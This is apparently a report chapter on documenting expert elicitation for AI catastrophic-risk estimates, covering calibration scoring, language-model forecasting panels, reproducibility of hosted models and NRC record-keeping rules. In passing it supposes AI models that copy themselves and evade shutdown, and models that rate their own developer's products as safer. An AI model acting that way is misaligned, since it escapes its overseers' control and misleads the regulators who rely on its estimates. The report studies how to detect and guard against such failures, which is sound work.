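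A perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, so an expert who scores 0.8 has not shown more skill than one who scores 0.4. She still gets twice the weight if the two experts' ranges are equally narrow.

Critics have also pointed out that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule. It depends only on how many true values fall in each of the four bins, so an expert can choose her ranges to produce the right totals. With 20 questions, she could make one range far too low and one far too high. For the other 18 she could give enormous ranges, with the middle value too low in half of them and too high in the rest. She would get a perfect score of 1 while knowing very little. Cooke's second score, which rewards narrow ranges, would penalise her, but it varies much less between experts than calibration does.

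The criticism that matters most for AI is Calleo's own, that the formula assumes the seed questions are independent when they rarely are. If all ten of expert B's questions were about AI benchmarks, the four answers above the high value might reflect a single surprise about the pace of progress. If the ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, the simplest correction halves *T* and raises B's score from 0.006 to 0.10, enough to pass the cutoff. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related.

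Adding questions doesn't solve this, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set is worth no more than about 15 independent questions. Organisers of an AI panel should therefore draw seed questions from AI progress and several other subjects, such as laboratory accident rates, sales of DNA synthesis equipment and past cyberattacks.

### Tests on unseen questions

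Expert B would not be unusual. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. This is a strong reason to test experts, however the results are used.

It is harder to say whether the scores should also set the weights. In an early comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens, performance weights did well. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the same product of scores that sets the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method. It also objects that they judged the weights on the same seed questions that had set them.

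Cooke and colleagues answered the second objection in 2020 with data from 49 studies, covering 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for many splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the unseen questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so performance weighting made calibration slightly worse. The first objection still applies, because the researchers again judged the results by the product of Cooke's two scores. For a regulator worried about underestimating a catastrophe, a narrower range with slightly worse calibration may not be an improvement.

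### Does skill carry over to catastrophes?

Cooke's method suggests an argument for relying on proven experts even when the question is about a rare catastrophe. Some experts are consistently better than others at judging uncertain quantities in their field. Whatever makes them better, such as knowledge, care or honesty about what they don't know, should also help them judge the catastrophe. Nobody can score answers about the catastrophe, so a regulator should give most weight to the experts who do well on questions with known answers.

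The first step has good support. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each artificial expert was a mixture of real ones. If good performance were just luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones. The real experts differed from one another far more than shuffling could plausibly produce, with significance levels of one in a million or smaller.

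There is very little evidence that accuracy on answerable questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophes. In the wet-lab survey, the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. That difference is small given how widely forecasters disagree about this probability. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

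These results don't prove that skill at predicting a trial fails to carry over to judging outbreaks. But if it did carry over, accurate forecasters should cluster around the right answer, and they don't. The middle half of the 15 best forecasters' outbreak estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70. For the whole group, it ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The best forecasters agreed a little more, but 15 people are too few to conclude much from that difference. Either the two skills have little to do with each other, or 12 overlapping questions can't identify the skilled people. In both cases, a regulator who listened only to the top 15 would still not know whether the risk was 0.01% or 0.7%.

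The two kinds of question also require different abilities. Seed questions can teach an expert that her 90% ranges are too narrow, but they don't teach her to distinguish a probability of 0.3% from one of 0.03%. In an interview, Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said of the tournament's estimates that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

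Seed questions are still worth asking. An expert whose ranges miss the truth half the time has shown that she is overconfident, and her colleagues should know that before they discuss her 5% estimate. But a good score on seed questions does not justify preferring one expert's estimate of 0.1% to another's estimate of 1%.

### What a quiet year can tell

Even fifty years without the event would be only weak evidence of whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. One such year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.012 (99.7% ÷ 98.5%), so a regulator who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.3% chance of being right. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 such years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

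An epidemic would be more informative than a year without one, since it would favour the higher estimate by five to one. Ranking forecasters after every year without an epidemic would do harm, because someone who always said 0% would get a perfect Brier score each time and stay at the top until an epidemic occurred.

Small probabilities can be tested over many rare events. If an expert gives a 0.3% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about three should happen. If 15 happen, that would suggest her small probabilities are about five times too low. Few experts will answer 1,000 questions, but a large panel could divide them up and be tested as a group. This would show whether its members estimate small probabilities well in general, but not whether they are right about engineered epidemics.

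### Intermediate steps and other tests

Experiments can check individual steps of a risk model, as the wet-lab trial did. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and suggests running such trials twice a year. That is cheap compared with the cost of a wrong decision about a widely used model. The post also recommends recording predictions beforehand, because a result is more informative when readers can see who expected a different one.

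The trial also shows how measured success rates for individual steps can be misused. In the internet group, the success rates on the three core tasks were about 55%, 18% and 12%. Multiplying them gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks, more than five times as many. Multiplying the rates treats the steps as unrelated, a mistake Righetti warned his reviewers about. The trial's rules added to the gap, because participants could start one of the tasks only after completing another.

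Near-term indicators are another possibility, but they may settle less than hoped. Karger described a project with 22 people in two equal groups. One group's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 averaged near 25%, and the other's averaged near 0.1%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. The best question was expected to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point.

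One reason is that neither side expected to be surprised. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that independent evaluators would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from AI tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Questions like this are worth keeping on the list because a surprising answer, though unlikely, would matter a great deal.

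Organisers can also test how experts respond to evidence. Before the trial's results came out, Active Site wanted forecasters to say how different results would change their outbreak estimates. When the institute asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Answers like these let a reviewer check whether each expert later changed her estimate as she said she would. An expert who said she would halve her estimate if the models gave no help, but then left it unchanged, should explain why.

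Finally, a reviewer can check whether an expert's numbers fit together. Suppose an expert puts the chance that the next trial finds large uplift at 20%, and the risk of an epidemic at 0.7% if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should then be 20% × 0.7% + 80% × 0.2%, or 0.3%. If she had said 1%, at least one of the four numbers would be wrong, and the reviewer could ask her which. The check catches careless answers, but an expert whose three epidemic estimates were all ten times too high would still pass.

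## Language models as panel members

Human experts rarely have time to answer forty questions twice, in several wordings, on three separate panels. Language models can do this in minutes, and an analyst can keep every prompt and written reason. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. When they reran the ransomware study with language models, each panel took about 11 minutes, and the cost was $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If such panels were as good as human ones, a regulator could demand a retest and a second panel for every estimate.

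### A Delphi study without people

Each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels has five *personas*, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts that the analyst adds to the prompt. For cyberattacks, they are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The same model plays all five. The personas go through the usual Delphi rounds, with a language model mediating instead of a human facilitator.

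Nobody knows the true risk of a ransomware attack, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on known quantities. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the personas the other agents' results, and averaged their estimates of the missing rate after a single round. On three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed them by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates would have missed by 12 to 20 points. Memorized scores don't seem to explain this accuracy, because the errors on Cybench were around three to four times as large when the researchers withheld the other agents' results.

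But this task is easier than estimating a risk, because most of the hidden agents are closely related to agents on the list, so a model can place one between a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger system. When the researchers withheld all the names, the correlation turned negative on two benchmarks and fell to 0.30 on the third. The largest error on one benchmark came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent on the list, which is the situation a developer faces when it is about to release its best model yet.

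The personas also gave a plausible range with each estimate. Depending on the benchmark, these ranges contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time. A reader who treated them as 90% ranges would find the true value outside them two to six times as often as expected.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with language models. In the malware workshop, where the two human groups had disagreed by 16.6 points on average, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the higher group and Claude within 13. The third study was a 2019 elicitation of 22 ice-sheet experts. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both model panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For the rise by 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' answers did not match the published study, even though their training data could have included it.

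### Five personas, one model

The most important result for reproducibility comes from the ransomware study, in which Lorenz and Fritz compared different personas on the same model with the same persona on different models.

| Average difference per question | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

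In the variance model, the personas correspond to the experts, and the underlying language model corresponds to a panel term that all five share. Discussion nearly eliminated the differences between personas but hardly changed the gap between language models, because each panel saw only its own answers. An analyst who treated the final half-point spread as the panel's uncertainty would overlook a gap between language models almost nine times as large. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models instead.

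The personas reached agreement mostly by moving towards the panel's average, which is the classic weakness of the Delphi method. The models cited that average or the mediator's feedback in about half of their written reasons, while the human experts did so in under 1% of theirs. The human experts also moved towards the average, but less. The spread within their panel fell by about a quarter, compared with about three fifths among Claude's personas.

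Organisers with a budget for five panellists should therefore use five models from different developers rather than one model with five personas. The choice of personas matters little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters in the malware study, the estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points.

### How many attackers?

Model panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on quantities. The table shows the median estimates for ransomware attacks with the most capable AI system in the study. The last row is the product of the two medians.

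| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Switching from one company's model to the other's changes the estimated number of attempts 19-fold, even before estimating how many succeed or what they cost.

The written reasons don't explain the gap. In the final round, every persona on both panels mentioned non-technical limits on these two quantities, such as law enforcement or a saturated market. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons people and models gave into 11 types and found that the types explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates, beyond what the panel and the question explained. A complete record of reasons may therefore reveal little about how a panel member reached an estimate.

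A language model can also give plausible reasons for a poor estimate. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine leading models on industrial hazard analysis under a safety standard for road vehicles. The models were much better at describing hazards than at rating them. The best score for assigning the final safety class was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These weaknesses affect published risk models. Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts and compared them with human experts on the ransomware scenario. They found that the language models gave similar probabilities but often expected AI to raise the quantities much less. The language models' estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models also expressed less uncertainty than the human experts, especially about the most capable AI systems.

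If the eight scenarios that only simulated experts assessed follow the same pattern, their totals are too low by human standards and their ranges too narrow. No single correction would work for every model, since Claude's estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's rerun were far above the human ones. Murray and colleagues had one expert review all the simulated values for implausible figures. This review should catch an extreme value, but probably not a consistent underestimate by a factor of two.

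### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The most prominent model panel on AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard that launched in September 2026 and runs weekly. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The panel consists of the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The published figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

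On 10 September 2026 the panel put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had given 0.3%, 2% and 5% a few months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the two panels' questions similar but not identical, so wording and timing may account for part of the threefold gap for 2050.

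The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must add up to 12%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Three models therefore gave fairly similar answers, while Opus 5's was at least three times lower, a split that the median alone doesn't show.

The institute trusts the forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. That is good evidence of skill on questions whose answers become known. But among people, such skill has had little connection with estimates of catastrophic risk, and nobody has shown that models are different.

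The membership rule can also change the median without any new information about risk, because the panel changes when a newer model overtakes one of the four. Suppose the two middle forecasts are 5.5% and 6.5%, and a model that answers 7% replaces Opus 5. The median rises from 6% to 6.75%. Running the old and new members side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change comes from the new member.

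To interpret a weekly change, a reader also needs to know how much each model's forecast varies between runs on the same day and how much it depends on the prompt. The web searches add to the variation between runs because two runs may find different articles.

### Repeatability without independence

The largest measurement of same-day variation covers 241 models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave them the general extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word and without web access. He asked it five times at every reasoning setting, and the queries cost about $35 in total.

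The intraclass correlation was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. The first figure is low partly because the models differ little from one another. Their averages had a standard deviation of only 4.6 percentage points, which implies that a single answer typically differs from the same model's average by about 4 points. A model that averages 10% might answer 6% on one run and 14% on the next. Averaging five answers reduces this noise by more than half and costs a few cents.

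The median estimate of the risk from the 241 models was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weaker evidence for 10% than agreement among 241 independent estimates would be, because averaging can't remove errors that the models share. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 would be only about as accurate as the average of two independent models.

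Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. They probably reflect the training data, including published polls, and developers' training choices. In 18% of the explanations, the model referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The survey's median was also 10% when it asked specifically about losing control of AI, the cause that the models named in 88% of their answers. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is estimating a probability or repeating one from its training data.

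Models may also be getting more repeatable and more alike for the same reasons. In Kauk's data, the standard deviation between models was 5.5 points for those released before March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested how models take risks rather than how they estimate them. They found that leading 2026 models behave more consistently than older ones because they more often choose the option with the highest expected value. If several models follow the same rule, each model's answers become more repeatable, but a second model adds less new information.

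Organisers can test whether models are repeating published estimates. They could tell the models in half the runs that a recent expert panel estimated 0.1%, and in the other half that it estimated 5%. If the answers follow the invented figure, published estimates in the training data could also have influenced the models. Organisers could also ask about obscure risks for which nobody has published an estimate. If models from different developers agree closely on well-known risks but not on these, much of their agreement probably comes from shared training data.

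### The same name, a different model

Even sending a model the same request twice may not produce the same answer. Most leading models are *hosted*, meaning that they run on a company's servers and outsiders can only send requests. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a hosted model identical requests to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent them again the next day. They had set a required agreement of 0.99 in advance but got 0.78. Agreement was no better when they repeated the requests on the same day. One known cause of such variation is that servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the calculations.

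Zhu and Zhang's task was close to a worst case because many candidates were nearly tied, so a tiny change could reorder the list. A risk estimate that changes from 1.2% to 1.3% for the same reason does no harm. Organisers should still measure the noise in a small trial before promising that anyone can reproduce a result within some margin. Zhu and Zhang calculate that a trial with about 2% of their requests would have exposed the problem.

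Changes to the model are more serious, since averaging can't correct for them. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed OpenAI's GPT models for 18 months and found that one model's accuracy changed sharply within a day, after an update to the service. A general name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a new version at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends requesting a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". That helps, but Zhu and Zhang got different rankings from repeated requests even with a dated version.

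The provider may also withdraw the model. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight hosted models extracted the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks, four were no longer available, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. A regulator could easily take more than ten weeks to review a developer's risk report.

A successful rerun can also be misleading. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which players can secretly make a different piece their "king". A model had to estimate the probability that each of its opponent's pieces was the "king". In an earlier study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had done worse than assigning every piece the same probability.

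Joshi got that result again with the original software and new games. On the same day, with the same model name but rebuilt software, the model's disadvantage shrank by about four fifths, and what remained could have been due to chance. The result therefore depended on the software, but the two versions differed in six ways, including the question format and the reasoning setting, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The next model tested, the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, did better than the equal guess with the rebuilt software.

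Changing the prompt can alter a language model's probability estimates more than rerunning the same prompt does. When Joshi changed only the order in which the prompt listed the pieces, the probabilities varied 2 to 15 times as much as when he repeated the question with the order unchanged, though he had only three informative positions to compare. Ten identical reruns may agree closely even when a trivial change to the prompt would give a different answer, so organisers of risk panels should shuffle the order of the evidence and vary the wording between runs.

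### When a developer's model rates its own products

A developer could ask its own model to estimate the risk of releasing that model, but the developer's training influences how the model answers questions about AI risk. Training that discourages alarming answers could lower the estimates, even if nobody intended to mislead. A company that wants to seem responsible might push them up instead. All four members of the Automated AI Risk Outlook's launch panel came from two companies whose products could contribute to the catastrophe being forecast. Four forecasts are too few to show a bias in either direction.

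A swap test, in which two companies' models each assess both companies' products, could reveal whether a model favors its own developer. Suppose company A's model puts the risk from A's product at 1% and from B's at 2%, while B's model reverses the figures. Each model rates its own developer's product as safer, which suggests bias. If A's product were safer, both models should give it the lower figure. The test won't detect a bias that both companies share, such as a tendency to play down the risks of AI in general.

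The NRC lets people with a stake in a licence present evidence but not make the estimates. The same rule suits a model from the developer being assessed, which could explain test results to the panel or look for gaps in the panel's reasoning. Models from other developers could then make the estimates. Those developers also have a conflict of interest, because they gain if a regulator blocks a competitor's product, so the panel should include models from several of them.

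Because model panels cost little, a developer could also run twenty in an afternoon and report only the most convenient result, which nobody does with human panels. If results typically vary by a factor of 1.5, the lowest of the twenty will be about half the usual figure. Each run would still look honest and fully documented. The developer should register the models, prompts and number of runs before starting, and an outside body should carry out the runs used in the assessment.

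Unreported runs are normal in research. Lorenz and Fritz, for example, disclose that the runs they report cost about $530 of the roughly $1,200 spent on the whole project. The archive for a risk report should include the unreported runs too.

### What to archive

A reviewer of a model panel needs some records that have no equivalent in a human study:

- the dated version of each model, the version string the provider returned, and the date and time of every run
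- the full text of every prompt, including the personas, the briefing and the mediator's summaries
- the settings, such as the reasoning level, the limit on output length and the randomness of the answers
- every raw reply from every run, including failed and discarded ones
- copies of the web pages the models read, because a link may lead to a different text a month later
- the software that sent the requests and extracted the numbers from the replies

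Joshi likewise wants any claim about a hosted model's behaviour to state which model was used, when, with what questions and under what settings. A reader who also has the raw replies can recompute the result after the provider has withdrawn the model. Sarkar could still check his own conclusions this way, and he found that another reasonable rule for merging repeated measurements would have changed the results for four of the eight models.

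Anyone who wants to rerun the panel years later needs the same model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a model with open weights, meaning parameters anyone can download, is fixed by definition, and advises keeping a copy where possible. Open models need not be much worse than closed ones. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, two of the three open models did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude, although they were new enough that their training data may have included the answers.

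Every panel should therefore include at least one open model as a fixed reference. If its estimate stays the same on the old evidence and rises on the new evidence, the new evidence accounts for the rise. If the hosted models' estimates rise even on the old evidence, those models or the service has changed.

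## What the record must contain

An *audit trail* is the record that lets a reviewer trace an estimate back to the reasons and evidence behind it. Suppose a panel of 25 experts reports a median of 1.5%. With a good trail, a reviewer can find the median answer, which is the 13th-highest, and read that expert's reason for it ("the model can fix the mistakes that stop most beginners"). She can then open the test report the expert relied on and check which version of the model was tested. If it was an older version, she can ask the developer whether the results still hold for the current one.

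If a research team retracts a laboratory trial, the organisers can also use the trail to look up which experts relied on it. Perhaps eight of the 25 did, and the median without them is 0.9%. The organisers can then go back to those eight instead of repeating the whole study.

### Ten steps from question to report

The NRC published its current guidance on elicitation in November 2024, after testing a draft in three reactor-safety projects. The guidance divides an elicitation into ten steps, most of which add to the record.

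The first three steps are planning. First, the organisers define the problem and its *boundary conditions*, the assumptions that all the estimates share. For an AI panel, these might be that the developer's safeguards are working and that the attacker has no laboratory training. If the organisers later change an assumption, they must record the change and make sure every expert knows about it. Second, they choose the panel, which includes the experts who make the estimates and the *technical integrators*, who question those experts and later combine their estimates without their involvement. Third, they write a project plan with a schedule, a description of each task and the worksheets on which experts will record their judgements and reasoning.

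Steps four to six prepare the panel. The organisers assemble the evidence and give all of it to every expert, noting each item's source, data collection method and limitations. They then discuss the questions with the experts until everyone understands them the same way. In training, the experts learn about common biases and, if the events are rare, practise estimating very low probabilities. The NRC wants some of this training to happen before the organisers assemble the evidence, because a biased choice of data affects every later step. At least some of the panel then pilot one or more questions using the real worksheets.

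Steps seven and eight are the elicitation, which normally involves three workshops. In the first, the experts examine the evidence but do not yet give estimates. In the second, they present and defend their estimates and may revise them, and the organisers record the reason for each revision. Afterwards every expert receives the compiled results to confirm, which should catch errors such as 0.1% typed as 1%. The integrators then combine the answers and apply the result to the decision it is meant for, to see whether the more extreme views would change that decision. In the third workshop, the panel challenges the combined result.

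Step nine is documentation, and step ten is peer review, which runs alongside all the others. Organisers can scale the steps up or down, but they must explain why they leave any out.

### What goes into the final report

For the NRC, the final report should indicate "what was done, why, and by whom". It asks for at least:

- a detailed description of the process, with a justification for any choice between alternatives and any departure from the basic principles
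- all the data the panel considered, including data it did not use
- the key assumptions
- each question, the resulting judgements and the reasoning behind them, along with the replies to peer reviewers
- any calculations the experts thought important
- how the results will be used, what might have biased them, and how long they will remain valid

It is easy to leave data the experts didn't use out of the record. If a panel's report on biological risk doesn't mention a wet-lab trial, a reader can't tell whether the experts found it uninformative or had never heard of it. She has reason to expect different answers from a better-informed panel only if they had never heard of it.

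The last item matters more for AI than for reactors. The NRC has the panel discuss in the first workshop how long its judgements will hold and under what conditions they should be updated, then return to the question in the third. A date is enough for a pipe, which ages slowly, but an estimate about AI also needs a list of events that would make it out of date, such as a new model passing a stated test or a trial reporting its results. If the 2025 biorisk study had included the condition "ask again if any of these scenarios comes true", it would have needed an update on the day it was published, because a model had already matched the virologists.

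An expired estimate may still be right, but someone has to check whether the reasons behind it still hold, which is much quicker if the record includes them. The NRC also wants documentation at every step. By the time someone writes the final report, an expert may no longer remember why she moved from 0.5% to 2% in the second workshop.

### A report for readers and files for recalculation

A complete record can be too long to read. Budnitz and colleagues dealt with this in 1997 by dividing the documentation of an earthquake study into two tiers. Tier 1 is the published report and its appendices, which describe the methods, main inputs and results, and name the authors who are professionally responsible for the study. Tier 2 is the much larger body of background material, which the analysis team keeps in a usable and, where appropriate, auditable form. It includes the data catalogue, supporting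 calculations and detailed records of internal and external reviews.

Readers of Tier 1 need to be able to learn what Tier 2 contains, so Tier 1 should describe the data files, what someone could do with them and how to open them, including whether a spreadsheet program can read them.

Budnitz and colleagues wanted the files to let a reviewer test how much each input matters without rerunning the analysis. A seismic study can involve tens of thousands of calculated curves, each based on a different combination of assumptions. The team should store every curve with a list of the assumptions that produced it. A reviewer who doubts an assumption can then pick out the curves that don't use it.

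The same idea would work for the ransomware model, which draws one of nine experts at random in each simulated run. Suppose the developer stores 90,000 runs as rows in a file, with columns for the expert, the value of each factor and the resulting loss. The mean loss is $20 million a year. A reviewer sorts the rows by expert and finds that eight experts' rows average $10 million and the ninth's average $100 million. Deleting the ninth expert's rows halves the mean. She now knows whose reasons to read first, without needing the code or a statistician. She can't use the stored runs to test a step she thinks the model leaves out, though. For that, someone has to build a new model.

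Budnitz and colleagues recommend including two kinds of sensitivity test in the published report. In one, the analyst changes a single input, keeps the others fixed and shows how far the result moves. In the other, the analyst calculates each input's share of the total uncertainty. In their example, the choice of model for how shaking weakens with distance accounts for about a quarter of the variance at the weakest shaking listed, over half at 0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity, and less than a fifth at the strongest. The most important input therefore depends on the size of the event. Similarly, in an AI risk model, the number of attackers might account for most of the uncertainty about small outbreaks, and the spread of the disease for most of the uncertainty about large ones. A single sensitivity test on the average loss would not show this difference.

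### How much effort is enough

A three-workshop elicitation is expensive, and not every question justifies the expense. The process that Budnitz's committee designed has four levels of increasing cost and complexity. According to the NRC, a small team at level 1 assesses the evidence with limited outside interaction. Level 2 adds specialists who present data or argue for particular views, with up to two face-to-face workshops. Level 3 has a larger team and at least three workshops, and level 4 adds a separate panel of expert evaluators.

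The original guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concentrated on level 4. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) added instructions for the two cheapest levels. They also set out a more rigorous way to decide whether an existing study needs replacing, revising or only refining, a decision AI developers will face often.

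Under the NRC's 2024 guidance, organisers choose the size of each part of a project according to how complex the question is, how much safety depends on it and what they can afford, and they justify each choice in writing. The guidance has no fixed levels because real projects kept falling between them. In one of the pilot projects, six experts both presented data and made estimates. The team replaced the first workshop with individual video interviews and held the second as a single group meeting.

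A cheaper study should document its answers as thoroughly as an expensive one. A panel of three that meets once will produce far fewer pages than a panel of 25 that meets three times, but it still needs to record a reason for each answer. A small panel arguably needs a better record, since each member has more influence on the result.

### Other rules, and whether to name the experts

NRC staff found that guidance from several organisations describes essentially the same elicitation process. The agency's 1996 position on radioactive waste describes when a formal elicitation may be warranted and which procedures are acceptable. It covers judgements used by applicants to show that a repository complies with the rules, and the NRC built it into its plan for reviewing the Yucca Mountain application. The record of an elicitation could therefore become evidence in a licensing decision. It would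 likewise serve as evidence if an AI developer used an expert panel to justify releasing a model.

The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation sets out protocols for the Sheffield, Cooke and Delphi methods. For a Sheffield study, the record must include notes of the discussion that led to the agreed curve. For a Cooke study, it must include the seed questions and the weights, and for a Delphi study, the summaries that experts saw between rounds.

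Health researchers have produced checklists for authors. In 2016 Cynthia Iglesias and colleagues published 16 reporting criteria for elicitations that supply numbers to health-economic models, and 11 for Delphi studies that collect expert opinion. ACCORD, a 35-item checklist from 2024, covers consensus methods in biomedicine, and DELPHISTAR, from the same year, covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Checklists for consensus studies need some adapting for risk estimates, because an author can report how the panel defined and reached agreement without telling a regulator how far apart the experts were at the start.

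All these approaches need a description of the method and the panel, but they differ on how much to disclose about who gave which answer. The NRC is the most open. Its experts must be willing to "be identified publicly with their judgments", and the report should give their names and backgrounds. Budnitz and colleagues require the published report to include each expert's map of earthquake sources if several experts supplied one. The EPA's 2011 white paper recommends an appendix with every elicited probability, and under Cooke's scrutability principle, reviewers get both the names and the individual assessments. A Delphi study, by contrast, depends on panellists not knowing who said what, at least until the last round ends.

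Naming the experts lets readers check their expertise and interests. It also makes experts take responsibility for their answers, which the NRC regards as a benefit. For AI risk, that responsibility could also distort the answers. An employee of a developer who privately puts the risk at 5% may write 0.5% if her managers will read it, and a researcher known for his warnings may find it hard to publish a low estimate.

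A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of names and, separately, every answer under a code such as "Expert 7". Someone independent of the developer keeps the key linking codes to names, so a reviewer with a good reason can find out whether the developer's former staff gave the lowest answers. Each expert should have the same code for every question, so that readers can follow one person's reasoning through the risk model. The organisers also have to remove identifying details from the written reasons, such as "in my laboratory in Rotterdam", though colleagues may still recognise someone on a panel of five.

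### A checklist for an AI risk estimate

The table adapts these rules to an elicitation about an AI system, adding items that the NRC's documentation list does not include, such as refusals and the language model version.

| Item | What to record | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Full wording, definitions, answer format and order of questions | Whether two experts could have read it differently |
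| Evidence pack and model version | Every document and its date, including unused ones; the model's version, tools and safeguards | Whether the evidence concerns the model on the market |
| Recruitment and refusals | Who nominated and chose the experts; how many declined or left, and why | Whether people with one view stayed away |
| Interests | Employers, funding, shares and any role in the project | Who gains from a high or low answer |
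| Training | Materials, practice questions and results | Whether the training suggested a number |
| Answers and reasons | Each expert's, from every round, with ranges | Whether the average hides two camps |
| Changes | Every change to a question, assumption or answer, with its date and reason | Whether it came before or after the organisers saw results |
| Exclusions | The excluded answers, the rule, and who applied it | What the result would be with them |
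| Aggregation rule | The formula, the date of choosing it, and the treatment of zeros and gaps | Whether the published figure is correct |
| Code | Scripts, software versions, random seed and stored runs | The same, for a simulated result |
| Sensitivity tests | Results under other rules and without each expert | Which judgement decides the outcome |
| Expiry | A date, and events that would end the estimate's validity sooner | Whether the estimate still applies |

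Several rows require dates so that a reader can tell, for example, whether the analyst chose the aggregation rule before or after seeing the answers.

The record must name the model and state which tools and safeguards the expert assumed it had, because the risk estimate applies only to that configuration. The same model may fail a task on its own but succeed with web search, and its safeguards may block a request that a version without them would answer.

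The record should include the experts' original answers even if the analyst replaces them with a simplified version. In one of the NRC's pilot projects, the team fitted a standard curve, the beta distribution, to the experts' estimates so that existing risk software could use them. Sometimes the curve could not match an expert's whole answer, and the team had to choose which part to match. The team acknowledged that in a few cases the curve may have hidden competing views of how the world works, which a reader could not detect from the fitted curves alone.

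### Four published studies

Four studies of AI risk show how much of this researchers already publish. For the 2025 biorisk study, the entries describe the public summary.

| Study | Recruitment | Individual answers | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk study | Types of institution; 46 experts and 22 superforecasters took part | Medians only | Median |
| Malware workshop | 20 invited, 11 accepted, 7 finished | Listed for seven people | Mean |
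| Ransomware study | 43 approached, 9 took part | Reasons and code promised separately | Simulation, one expert per run |
| Delphi study of AI risks | 272 took part | Public data | Mean |

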